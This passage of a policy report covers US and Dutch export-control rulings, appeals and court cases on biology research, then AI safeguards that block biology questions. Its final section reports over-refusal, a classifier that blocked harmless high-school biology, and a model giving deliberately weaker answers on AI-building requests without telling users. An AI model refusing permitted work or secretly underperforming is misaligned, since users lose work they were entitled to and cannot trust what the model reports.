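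Consultation between the departments doesn't remove the problem. Since 2018, the U.S. Code has required Commerce to consult Defense, State and Energy, as appropriate, about classifying any item that the departments jointly consider significant enough. An ordinary laboratory instrument may never meet that test. State and Defense must review a request when a company asks whether a slightly altered part is "specially designed", but even then BIS warns that nobody may cite the answer as evidence that the EAR apply.

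The State Department puts the risk of getting jurisdiction wrong on exporters. When it revised Category XII of the Munitions List, which includes imaging and guidance equipment, a commenter complained about having to seek a CJ determination when the government was unsure about an item. The department replied in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that exporters must determine jurisdiction themselves, and correctly. Officials have to question an application to Commerce that looks wrong, and a CJ determination is their only official way to resolve the matter.

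A few Munitions List entries also use CJ determinations to define what State controls. Category II, in the eCFR, covers certain developmental guns that the Defense Department funded, but excludes any that a CJ determination has found to be subject to the EAR. A Commerce classification would not have the same effect.

### What a researcher gains by relying on a ruling

Neither section 748.3 nor State's rule on CJ determinations bars the government from penalizing someone who acted on a ruling. The protection is mostly indirect, because a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Prosecutors would find it very hard to show one if the researcher had described her item honestly and been told in writing that she needed no license.

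A civil penalty doesn't depend on willfulness, so the ruling would mainly support an argument for leniency. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, officials should ordinarily treat an effective compliance program as a mitigating factor in civil penalty cases. A university that asks for rulings in doubtful cases could cite those rulings as part of such a program.

How much a ruling protects a researcher also depends on the kind of ruling. If State decides that her item is not on the Munitions List, she doesn't need a license from State but must still follow Commerce's rules. If Commerce decides that the item is EAR99, she has the best available answer on its classification, but State could still decide later that it is on the Munitions List. An opinion that BIS would probably grant a license does not protect her if she ships without applying for one.

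The researcher must also have told officials everything that matters. BIS's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* limits formal answers to complete written applications supported by all relevant facts. Suppose a biologist asks State about an antibody but omits the Defense Department contract that funded it. Her ruling will be based on incomplete facts and will be of little use if an investigator finds the contract.

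BIS can also change its interpretations. Its list of published opinions includes one from November 2007 on permanent employees' access to controlled technology, and BIS notes there that it supersedes an interpretation from February 2006. An employer who had relied on the earlier interpretation had to adjust after 21 months. The superseded text is no longer on the list.

### When the item or the list changes

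A ruling covers the item as the applicant described it, under the control list as it stood at the time. Manufacturers can keep a product stable for years, but research materials change more often. A strain that received a ruling in the spring may carry another gene by the autumn, and the researcher has to decide whether the change matters enough to request a new ruling.

The lists change as well. In January 2025, the State Department's *Munitions List Targeted Revisions* (2025) added some items to the Munitions List, removed others and clarified certain entries, with effect from 15 September. State made further changes in August. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025) reported that Commerce might now regulate some of the removed items, and that State urged exporters to work out which department regulates their items and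 to consider a CJ request if unsure.

Someone with an old ruling may therefore keep applying to State for licenses she no longer needs, or keep shipping an item without a license after State has added it to its list. The rules on rulings don't require either department to warn past applicants that an amendment has made their ruling out of date, so a university needs its own system for checking old rulings against new lists.

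Rulings can also influence the lists. The State Department uses CJ reviews, along with public feedback and consultation between agencies, to find items to add, remove or describe more clearly. A scientist who asks about a badly described item may help get the wording fixed for everyone.

### What outsiders can see

State publishes more individual results than Commerce does, so a researcher with a similar item can see how State ruled. But the short published entry doesn't show which facts decided the case. If State ruled that an engineered organism was outside the Munitions List, for instance, she wouldn't know whether the reason was its function, its funding or its design history.

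Commerce's published opinions contain much more reasoning, but BIS lists only 40, and just four of those date from after 2014. Most interpret rules or entries in general terms, so a researcher usually can't find out how BIS classified an instrument like hers.

A confidentiality provision in the 2018 export statute requires officials to withhold classification and advisory opinion requests, and the responses to them, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest. The provision also covers license applications and evidence from investigations. It blocks requests for these records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

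Outside the executive branch, the chair or ranking minority member of a relevant congressional committee can still request the files, and GAO also has access. A committee may disclose confidential submissions only if the full committee finds that withholding them is contrary to the national interest, and GAO may disclose them only to Congress. The committees and GAO can therefore check for patterns of error, but an individual applicant can't use what they find to argue that BIS treated a similar item differently.

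Confidentiality also doesn't protect an applicant from enforcement. Federal officials who obtain information relevant to enforcing the statute must pass it to the agencies that enforce it. A scientist who mentions in her request that she has already mailed the strain abroad may be reporting a violation.

The provision binds only the government, so applicants can normally share their own rulings. Daniel Bernstein published his letters from the State Department, and others learned from them. A university could also publish a classification, after removing anything its partners consider secret.

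### The case for confidentiality and what it costs

Companies have good reason to want these files kept confidential, because competitors would be keen to read them. A useful request contains unpublished specifications and design documents, and a request about a transaction can name the customer. If applicants expected publication, some would leave out details that officials need, and others would rely on their own judgment instead of asking.

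Academic applicants have a similar interest. A biologist may need to describe a construct before she has published it or filed a patent, and she wouldn't want a rival laboratory to learn about it from a government website.

The security argument against publication is also serious, particularly in biology. A complete collection of rulings would show which items fall just outside the controls, and a weapons program could use it to choose what to buy. Detailed reasons might add to the risk by identifying the feature that makes an item dangerous.

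Officials who decide thousands of requests a year develop working interpretations of the rules, and nearly all of these stay inside the government. A researcher can't look up how officials treated similar items, so she has to file a new request, which adds to the queue. She also can't tell whether officials have been consistent. Large companies can compare their own past rulings, but a laboratory filing for the first time has none.

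BIS avoided much of this conflict in its opinion on the word "gene" by publishing its reasoning without the requester's name. This works well when the question is about the meaning of a general term, but it would work less well for an unusual organism that only one or two laboratories study, because the description would identify the applicant.

### Appeals within the departments

The State Department has a two-stage appeal. Under the ITAR's rule in the eCFR, the applicant first asks the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls in writing to reconsider, and the official must answer in writing within 30 days. An applicant who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. The rule sets no deadline for this second answer and doesn't require reasons at either stage.

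Both officials work for the State Department, which made the original decision, and the applicant has no right to a hearing or an outside expert. State's firm 30-day limit is still better than what Commerce promises, though State left Bernstein's appeal undecided for years.

Commerce's rules, in BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS. They exclude some actions from these appeals, including the issuing of regulations, most penalties and decisions about certain lists of restricted parties. The rules don't mention classifications or advisory opinions by name, and neither is among the exclusions.

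A laboratory can very probably appeal a classification. It is a formal decision, and if BIS places the laboratory's flow cytometer in 3A069, the laboratory may need a license that it would not need if the instrument were EAR99. That looks like a direct and adverse effect. An appeal against an advisory opinion is more doubtful, because the opinion doesn't commit BIS to anything. BIS could reply that the applicant has lost nothing yet and should apply for the license, then appeal if officials refuse it. The argument for an appeal is stronger when BIS has interpreted a provision so that ordinary research requires a license.

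The appellant must appeal within 45 days of the date on the written notice. She must submit a full statement that explains exactly how the action harms her and why the Under Secretary should change it. She can also request an informal hearing, normally held in Washington, but the Under Secretary may refuse. At a hearing she may speak about materials already submitted or made available by the department, and the courts' rules of evidence don't apply. She must pay for any transcript she wants.

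The Under Secretary may consult anyone before deciding, which could include a microbiologist with no stake in the case. The Under Secretary may also hand the decision to another BIS official, so the appeal need not involve anyone from outside the bureau. The written decision must give reasons and is final. It must come within "a reasonable time", which sets no fixed date even for someone whose classification was already months late. The original action stays in effect during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

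This procedure has gaps for researchers. An applicant who has received no answer can't easily use it, because the 45-day deadline runs from a written notice. A classification that BIS issued to a manufacturer might directly affect a scientist who uses the company's instrument, but the file is confidential, and the deadline may have passed before she hears of the classification.

If she objects to an entry on the Commerce Control List itself, she can ask BIS at any time to amend the regulation. This is a request for a new rule, not an appeal, and she would have to persuade officials that the change makes sense for other exporters too.

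### What courts may review

A researcher can't use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and decisions, to ask a judge whether BIS classified her instrument reasonably. People can often challenge agency decisions in court under that act. However, with two exceptions for matters covered elsewhere in the statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts Commerce's export functions from most of the act, including its provisions on judicial review.

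The Export Administration Act of 1979 contained a similar exemption, and the National Academies noted that it was the only major export control statute to do so. In *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended repeal. It considered the exemption unnecessary and court review of Commerce's actions generally appropriate. Because exports are a sensitive area, it wanted Congress to design the review to burden foreign policy and national security as little as possible. Congress kept the exemption when it replaced the statute in 2018.

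The law for State, section 2778(h) of title 22, is more direct. It bars judicial review when the President, or an official acting for him, designates items as defense articles "in regulations". That clearly shields the Munitions List from review, but it is less clear whether it also shields a CJ determination, which is a letter about one item. In 1996 a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* that it does. The Seventh Circuit appeals court disagreed in the *Pulungan* case in 2009.

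Neither law has kept courts from hearing constitutional claims. Judges considered Bernstein's and Junger's First Amendment arguments but did not review how officials had classified the programs. BIS's rules also allow it to show classified information to a judge in private during some litigation, but this provision gives nobody a right to court review.

A First Amendment claim is the most useful of these to a researcher who has not been charged with a crime. She can argue that restricting a paper, a protocol or source code restricts speech, though her argument would be much weaker for a vial of bacteria. Claims about fair notice and the right to a jury usually arise after the government has brought charges, as they did for Doli Pulungan and for Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei.

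### Pulungan and the unpublished ruling

In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to export 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a license. The Munitions List then covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications" but did not name models. Leupold had asked the State Department about this model after launching it in 2002, and the department had replied in 2003 that it was a defense article. The department did not publish that answer, and prosecutors did not claim that Pulungan knew of it.

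At Pulungan's trial, an official from State's defense trade office testified that the office considered the scope to be manufactured to military specifications. He would not tell the court what the specifications were or why the scope met them, and the prosecution did not produce the ruling. The judge still instructed the jury that the scope was a defense article as a matter of law, because she read section 2778(h) as barring any inquiry into that question. The jury convicted Pulungan, and she sentenced him to 48 months in prison.

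In *United States v. Pulungan*, the Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction. Easterbrook (2009) reasoned that section 2778(h) protects only designations in regulations, and State had not put its conclusion about this scope in one. The government therefore had to prove that the scope met the description on the list. He objected to a designation that an unnamed official makes by unspecified criteria, keeps in a desk drawer and brings out only for a criminal trial, calling this a tactic "usually associated with totalitarian régimes".

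The court left most of State's power intact. If the regulation had named this riflescope, Pulungan could not have challenged its place on the list. The court also accepted that some of the proof might have to stay secret, and pointed to a statute that lets judges handle classified evidence without disclosing it publicly. Easterbrook suggested that State add the models it had tested to the regulation as examples, which would warn the public and put those designations beyond review.

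The court reversed on the narrower ground that the government had not proved Pulungan knew the scopes needed a license, which it conceded it had to prove. He had lied to business associates and tried to hide the destination, but apparently because he thought an arms embargo on Indonesia was still in force, when it had ended two years earlier. The court held that he would win even if the scope was a defense article. Prosecutors can therefore argue that the court's remarks on unpublished rulings were not essential to the outcome, although they are the part of the opinion that matters most to people who cannot see the government's files.

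### Wu and the ruling after the fact

Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and shipped them to China. In June 2006 they exported two models of phase shifter, a microchip that adjusts the timing of a wave, without a license. A jury convicted them of exporting defense articles, along with many other offenses.

The government had given conflicting answers about these chips. Commerce classified them as dual-use items in February 2002. In August 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that State should control them, but nobody made this advice public. State issued a CJ determination for one model in December 2007, 18 months after the exports. It never issued one for the other model, but certified to the court before trial that the chip was on the Munitions List.

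In *United States v. Wu* (Lynch, 2013), the trial judge had told the jury not to question the State Department's determinations, and the First Circuit found this unconstitutional. It held that the government could not decide after the exports that they had been illegal and prevent the jury from deciding the question. Jurors had to decide for themselves whether the chips met the description on the Munitions List in June 2006. The court vacated each defendant's two convictions for exporting defense articles. It did not decide whether section 2778(h) protects CJ determinations in general, because it objected to the timing of these determinations.

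The court upheld the other convictions it reviewed, 15 of Wu's 17 and 11 of Wei's 13. Some of these were for exporting signal converters on Commerce's list. The trial judge had made a similar mistake in her instructions on those charges, but the court found it harmless. The published entry set a clear technical threshold, covering converters rated to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The manufacturer's documents gave that range for the part the court examined, and the defendants did not dispute the specifications, so there was little for a jury to decide.

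The decision is less helpful to someone who received an adverse ruling before she acted. Lynch distinguished two earlier cases, in which juries had to accept a government designation, on the ground that officials had made those designations before the defendants acted. A ruling that an item is controlled also makes it much harder for the recipient to deny knowing that she needed a license. Asking can therefore increase a researcher's legal exposure if she goes ahead despite an adverse answer.

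Not requesting a ruling carries a risk too. Wu and Wei argued that the Munitions List was too vague to give fair notice, and the court admitted that an ordinary person might not see a military purpose in a tiny microchip. But it rejected their claim, partly because their suppliers had warned them and they ran a sophisticated business with military customers. It added that they could have requested a CJ determination before exporting. A court might reason the same way about a university with its own export office. That reasoning would be less fair to a biologist who tried to request a determination but could not get the manufacturer's authorization. The court considered that obstacle only in a footnote, where it saw no reason to doubt that Wu and Wei could have obtained the authorization letter if they had tried.

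## How biologists have sought and contested rulings

The people who challenged US export rulings in court dealt in software, riflescopes and microchips. In a comparable biology dispute in the Netherlands, a virologist and his employer contested the government's demand that he get an export license for a scientific paper. American biologists also have their own procedure, outside export control, for asking the government to stop regulating a weakened strain or a toxin modified to be less potent.

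### A license for a manuscript

Ron Fouchier worked at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. In September 2011 he announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 avian influenza that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people. He submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended leaving out some details. It reversed itself in March 2012 after reading a revised version, though a third of its members still opposed publication.

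The US government relied on this board's advice, not export law, to decide whether the paper could appear, but export law still affected who could read it in the meantime. According to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), the researchers had reluctantly accepted the board's first recommendation, and US and Dutch export controls applied while publication was on hold. This is consistent with the US exclusion for fundamental research, which depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. Advice meant to keep the details from the public had also made it harder to consult experts about them. Foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the revised manuscripts only after both governments granted licenses, and they saw only paper copies that they had to return.

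In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send his manuscript to *Science*. The European Union's dual-use regulation, number 428/2009, required member states to license exports of listed technology to countries outside the Union, and its list included highly pathogenic H5 influenza viruses. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal. A deliberate or severely negligent violation could bring six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

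Some scientists thought the government was misusing the law. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told the infectious disease news service CIDRAP that export licenses were meant for tangible, clearly listed things. But the regulation also expressly covered technical data sent by email. Applying it to a journal article was new, however, and in a September 2012 letter to parliament, three members of the Dutch cabinet admitted that the government had no worked-out requirements for handling dual-use research at the funding, research or publication stage (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, lower house document, 2012).

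Fouchier at first refused to apply. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He applied under protest on 24 April, and the government granted the license without conditions three days later. Officials had already discussed the risks and benefits with scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague, so those three days were not the whole review. The minister who announced the decision said he had considered freedom of research, health, safety and the American board's advice. *Science* published the paper in June.

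### Basic research and the public domain

Erasmus now had its license but wanted to establish that Fouchier had never needed one. It filed a formal objection, which the government rejected in December 2012, and then went to court.

Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, reports that both sides accepted that the EU list covered H5N1 and technology relating to it. They disagreed about two exemptions. One is for "basic scientific research", which the regulation defines as work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The other is for information in the public domain, meaning information already available with no restrictions on passing it on.

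Fouchier argued that his project was basic research because its overall purpose was to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The government replied that even if that purpose was fundamental, the project's individual phases had practical objectives. On the second exemption, he argued that his methods were already in the scientific literature and that he had only applied public information systematically. The government answered that known methods can still produce new results, and that the journal's decision to publish showed that his were new.

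On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on both points. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court held that the work was not basic research, because making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal. It also held that the findings were not in the public domain, because the team had made choices that led to entirely new outcomes. The judges accepted that licensing could delay papers and restrict access to the most sensitive findings, but they gave more weight to monitoring proliferation. They dismissed as hypothetical the objection that no other EU country would require a license in a similar case.

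The court's reasoning is more convincing on the public domain than on basic research. A chemist who combines published techniques to make a new compound has discovered something nobody could have looked up. On basic research, the difficulty is that most experiments have a practical goal when judged by a single step. The definition depends on what the work is *primarily* directed towards, and researchers can seek a concrete result in order to find a general explanation. Fouchier had weakened his own case, though, by also promoting the study as useful for disease surveillance, vaccines and drugs.

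Much of this argument would not have arisen under US law. Charatsis points out that the American exclusion for fundamental research also covers applied research. A court applying it to Fouchier's paper would have asked whether he was free to publish and intended to, and his practical aims would have mattered much less. The Dutch court had to classify the experiment's purpose, which scientists often describe differently to a funder and to a journal.

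The court also held that individual researchers may not decide whether their own work is basic, reasoning that states could not otherwise meet their obligation under United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 to counter the spread of biological weapons. Researchers still have to make the first judgment. In October 2015 the Dutch health minister told parliament that scientists must check before publication whether they need an export license (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*, 2015). A Dutch scientist is in much the same position as an American who classifies her own work, because the government can later overrule her.

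### The appeal and the questions it left open

Fouchier appealed. Enemark dates the Amsterdam appeals court's decision to 18 June 2015, and the court published its judgment in July. It held that a court can hear a challenge only if winning could leave the applicant better off. Fouchier already had an unconditional license and had lost nothing apart from legal fees, and he could not ask for a judgment just because it might matter in future cases. The court therefore did not rule on either exemption. It also held that, for the same reason, the government should not have considered his objection and the district court should not have heard the case, so it annulled the 2013 judgment as well as rejecting the appeal.

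The ruling removed the judgment against Fouchier, so no judgment upheld the requirement any longer. The government told parliament that the ruling left the export control system intact, and it was right that no court had struck down the requirement.

The decision makes it hard for scientists to challenge the license requirement. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) is largely an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. He understood the court to mean that a scientist could sue if the government refused her a license, or if she did not want to apply for one. If she applies and gets the license, she no longer has a case. If she sues first, she may have to hold back her paper for years, since more than three years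 passed between Fouchier's application and the appeal decision. If she publishes without a license, she risks prosecution. Most scientists would presumably apply, leaving the legal question open. American courts, by contrast, heard Peter Junger's challenge to the encryption rules although he never applied for a license.

Several other questions about publication also remain unsettled:

- **Journals inside the EU.** Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist would formally need no license to publish in a Dutch journal, or perhaps in any EU journal. But readers around the world could see an online article within minutes, and as far as he knew neither court had addressed this.
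- **Conferences.** Fouchier had described his first results in Malta before anyone asked for a license. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a talk, or to questions afterwards.
- **The exporter.** An author sends a manuscript to an editor, who may send it to reviewers in other countries. The Dutch government treated the author as the exporter because he could withdraw the article before publication, but Charatsis finds it unclear whether author and editor share legal responsibility.
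- **The end user.** Export officials normally consider who will receive an item. A published article has no particular recipient, so they have to judge its release to everyone.

This last difficulty also limits the answers officials can give. Enemark objects that the EU regulation left governments to choose between refusing a license and allowing full publication. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete findings to a list of named scientists. This would give useful details to people who need them for public health work, although it would do less for the author's career than a journal article. Someone would have to decide who belongs on the list, which could be as contentious as deciding whether to publish.

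### The advisory committee that the Dutch government refused

After the dispute, the Royal Netherlands Academy proposed a permanent committee that scientists could consult about security. Among other things, the committee would have told them early on whether they would need an export license, which is close to a ruling procedure. Scientists would have kept primary responsibility for their work and could have returned to the committee if their results were unexpected. Fouchier's team had not expected its findings, so a single check at the funding stage might have missed the problem.

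The government declined, saying researchers could get advice from the export control office at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the biosecurity office at the national public health institute. Van der Bruggen replied that misuse of research is a broader subject than export control, and that both offices were part of the government and so not independent. In Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research*, Erik van de Linde of the Academy doubted that Foreign Affairs staff were fully up to date on virus mutations. Neither objection proves that the offices gave bad advice, and the public health institute presumably employs people who understand viruses. But a scientist would still have had to work out which office to ask, and whether one office's answer would satisfy the other.

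### Excluding a weakened strain from the select agent rules

The United States has a procedure for biologists who think a particular organism or toxin is regulated as more dangerous than it is. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees who may possess, use and transfer "select agents", the biological agents and toxins that the government regulates because they could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The program's rules apply to work inside the country, including at laboratories that never export anything.

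Some strains of a dangerous organism are too weak to pose a severe threat, and researchers often prefer to work with these. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, an individual or institution may ask the program to exclude a weakened strain, or a toxin modified to be less potent or toxic, from its requirements by submitting a written request with supporting scientific information. The program decides whether the strain or modified toxin poses a severe threat, so the evidence has to be about what it does. A commodity jurisdiction request, by comparison, requires sales figures and a design history.

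The program's staff review the request and, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document*, may consult the Intragovernmental Select Agents and Toxins Technical Advisory Committee. Its members are experts from the health and agriculture departments and other parts of the federal government, with no outside scientists. The committee can advise on an individual strain, whereas Commerce's technical advisory committees have no formal role in individual requests.

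The Federal Select Agent Program sends the applicant a written decision, and an exclusion takes effect as soon as the program notifies her. Until then the strain remains subject to all the rules, according to the program's *FAQ*. There is no default rule in her favor, so any delay works against her. If the program refuses, she can ask for reconsideration by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or the head of the agriculture department's animal and plant health agency. They must give written reasons but need only answer "as promptly as circumstances allow", which is no firmer than the "reasonable time" Commerce allows itself for appeals.

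Asking for a strain to be freed from regulation carries less risk than asking for an export-control ruling. If the request is refused, the strain stays regulated, whereas an adverse export ruling can increase the applicant's legal exposure.

#### The published list

The Federal Select Agent Program publishes the exclusions it grants in *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions*, a list of strains and toxins that are no longer subject to the rules. It bases its decisions on consultations with experts, published studies and information from applicants. In a typical entry, for a weakened strain of African swine fever virus, the program gives the date of the exclusion, 27 January 2020, and explains how the strain differs from its parent. It also reports that animals exposed to increasing doses did not develop clinical signs of disease, and cites the scientific literature.

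Other researchers can rely on these entries, even years later, without filing their own requests. Martinos Center's *Who must complete the “Select Agent Research” attachment?* reproduces grant guidance under which applicants who will use only an excluded strain should name it and note the exclusion, because the select agent requirements do not apply. If nobody has obtained an exclusion for their strain, applicants should report whether they have applied for one or intend to.

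The list is less useful for judging how well the procedure works. It contains only successful requests, so it doesn't show how often the program refuses. The swine fever entry gives the date the exclusion took effect but not the date of the request, so readers can't tell how long the applicant waited.

#### How an exclusion ends

An excluded strain becomes subject to the select agent rules again if any manipulation restores or enhances its virulence, and the same applies to a modified toxin that regains its activity. As the rule is worded, a change with no such effect does not end the exclusion. This gives researchers a test based on risk. Commerce and State have no similar general test for deciding when an old ruling no longer covers an altered strain.

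The test can be hard to apply because a researcher may not know beforehand whether a change will affect virulence, and she could create a regulated organism unintentionally. An exclusion also lifts only the select agent rules, so she still has to check the export control lists before sending the strain abroad.

### How the procedures compare

| | Dutch license for Fouchier's paper | Select agent exclusion | US export rulings |
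|---|---|---|---|
| Biological expertise | Government officials decided after hearing from scientists and security experts | Program staff decide and may consult a committee of federal experts | Commerce or State officials decide; no outside expert has a formal role |
| What the decision covers | One manuscript | A particular strain or modified toxin | An item, software, technology or service, or the meaning of a rule |
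| What the public sees | The minister's decision and the court judgments | Each exclusion, with reasons and references | Brief entries for CJ determinations and selected advisory opinions, but almost no classifications |
| Use by later researchers | Little, since the courts left the main question open | Anyone who works with the excluded strain can rely on it | Mainly the applicant, except for published opinions |

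Some of these differences come from the subject matter. Many laboratories can hold the same strain, so one decision about it can serve them all. Each paper is different and needs no further decision about publication once it is public, so a decision on it can help other authors only if officials give reasons that also apply to their papers.

But subject matter can't explain why Commerce keeps its classifications of instruments confidential. Laboratories around the world may own the same model of flow cytometer, just as they may hold the same strain. If Commerce published the model's name, its classification and a sentence or two of reasons, other owners would not have to ask. The confidentiality is a design choice that comes from the 2018 export statute.

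Security is a better reason for some of the secrecy, but it hardly applies to the exclusions list, which contains only things that reviewers consider too weak to pose a severe threat. Security is also a weak reason to withhold the classification of a common laboratory instrument whose specifications are in the manufacturer's catalog.

The difference in expertise also comes partly from how the programs are designed. The select agent program deals only with biological agents and toxins, while Commerce has to judge microchips and machine tools as well. Commerce does have specialists, such as Betty Lee, who held a doctorate and worked in its Chemical and Biological Controls Division. In *Impact of U.S. Export Regulations on the Timely Response*, she wrote about the exchange of virus samples after the 2009 influenza pandemic and called worldwide cooperation in exchanging samples and producing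 vaccines essential. One official's paper doesn't show how much expertise the whole division has. Commerce could still give its specialists a standing group of scientists to consult on difficult requests, as the select agent program does, without giving up the final decision.

### How often biologists ask

According to Charatsis, the European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 manuscripts a year with information about pathogens on the EU list. Yet the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs told Erasmus Magazine that it had received no license applications for scientific publications in 2014 or 2015. The district court's judgment against Fouchier was in force for much of those two years.

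This doesn't prove that scientists were breaking the law. A paper can discuss a listed virus without containing information needed to produce it, and some authors may have asked officials informally and learned that they didn't need a license. Others may never have considered export law, or may have decided for themselves that their research was basic, although the district court had said that decision was not up to them. Whatever the reasons, the flood of applications that virologists had feared did not arrive in those two years.

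American figures show less about biologists, because the totals that Commerce and State publish don't include how many requests came from life scientists. Even the request behind Commerce's published opinion on the word "gene" may not have come from a laboratory, since its seven hypothetical orders suggest a DNA supplier. The totals also don't show whether biologists seldom need an export ruling, or need one but settle for their university export office's advice because an official answer would come too late.

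## What happens when an AI system refuses a biology question

An AI system accepts or refuses a biologist's question in seconds, normally before anyone at the company has read it, while the Commerce Department can take months to classify her instrument for export. Depending on which part of the system refused, she may get a notice that her message was blocked, a polite refusal, or an answer from a weaker model.

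### Where a refusal can arise

The first check comes before the model starts work. Developers run safeguard classifiers, separate AI models that screen prompts and answers for hazardous content. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four companies had a filter that could block a request even if the model itself would have answered it.

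A biomedical researcher met such a block in August while using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the researcher's post in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, Codex stopped and a notice appeared. According to the notice, OpenAI could not display the content because it takes special care with biological requests that could pose security risks, and eligible researchers could apply for "Trusted Access". The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. It gave the general subject, but not the rule or the words that had triggered the block. It also left unclear whether the filter had blocked the prompt or an answer the model had already begun, which makes it hard to know what to rephrase.

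If a prompt passes the filter, the model may still refuse it, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The user then gets an ordinary written reply, which sometimes includes a reason. But the model generated that reason, and the user can't check whether it matches the developer's policy.

Some systems switch models instead of refusing. When a classifier flags a biology prompt to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers in its place. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable redirects biology questions openly, but the notice can be easy to miss. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A user who sees the notice still can't tell what the stronger model would have answered.

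By design, Fable also gave weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Fortune reported a backlash from researchers and developers, who thought a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. Anthropic did not do this with biology requests, but if a developer did, users could hardly detect it.

Finally, a company can act against the user's account. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of violating its usage policy, or limit, suspend or terminate their access. It says that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation.

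A single refusal may not show that a question is off limits, because Wintermute and colleagues found that refusals varied between runs of the same task. If an AI agent is working through a long analysis, a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail.

### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same day that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic warned that some legitimate scientific work could go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and expected this to happen less over time.

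Users soon found how conservative the classifier was. Silicon Canals reported that when The Verge and Business Insider tried harmless questions, "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about prions, mRNA vaccines and the basics of how cancer works. A disease-modeling researcher at the Gates Foundation complained that the classifier fired almost as soon as a new Claude Code session began.

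An unsigned test from that month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some numbers. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from a public set of exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects, and sent them to both models through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable's classifier blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
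| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security, high-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The sample is small, but the high-school biology result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the classifier blocked half of such questions, each independently, it would block 15 in a row only about once in 33,000 tests. The gap between high-school biology and virology is less certain because it rests on only four questions.

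In this test the tool returned an error instead of an answer from Opus, with a message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". A student who saw this after asking about giraffes could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was accusing her of breaking its rules, although the company's own policy is that a block doesn't prove a violation.

Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A precise classifier takes time to build because it has to separate harmful questions from harmless ones and withstand attempts to trick it. Anthropic chose to release Fable with a very broad classifier instead of delaying it for weeks or months, so that people in other fields could use the model, and accepted that biologists would be frustrated.

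Anthropic trains the classifier using written rules that it calls a constitution. Over the summer the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that the new version reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent.

That figure is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless questions the classifier still stops. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the figure but applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim. On either reading, students, patients and doctors gained most. Fable continued to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology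 research.

### What the benchmarks measured

The complaints show that filters stopped harmless questions, but not how often they stop real research, or whether they catch real hazards. Wintermute and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, tried to measure both. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents:

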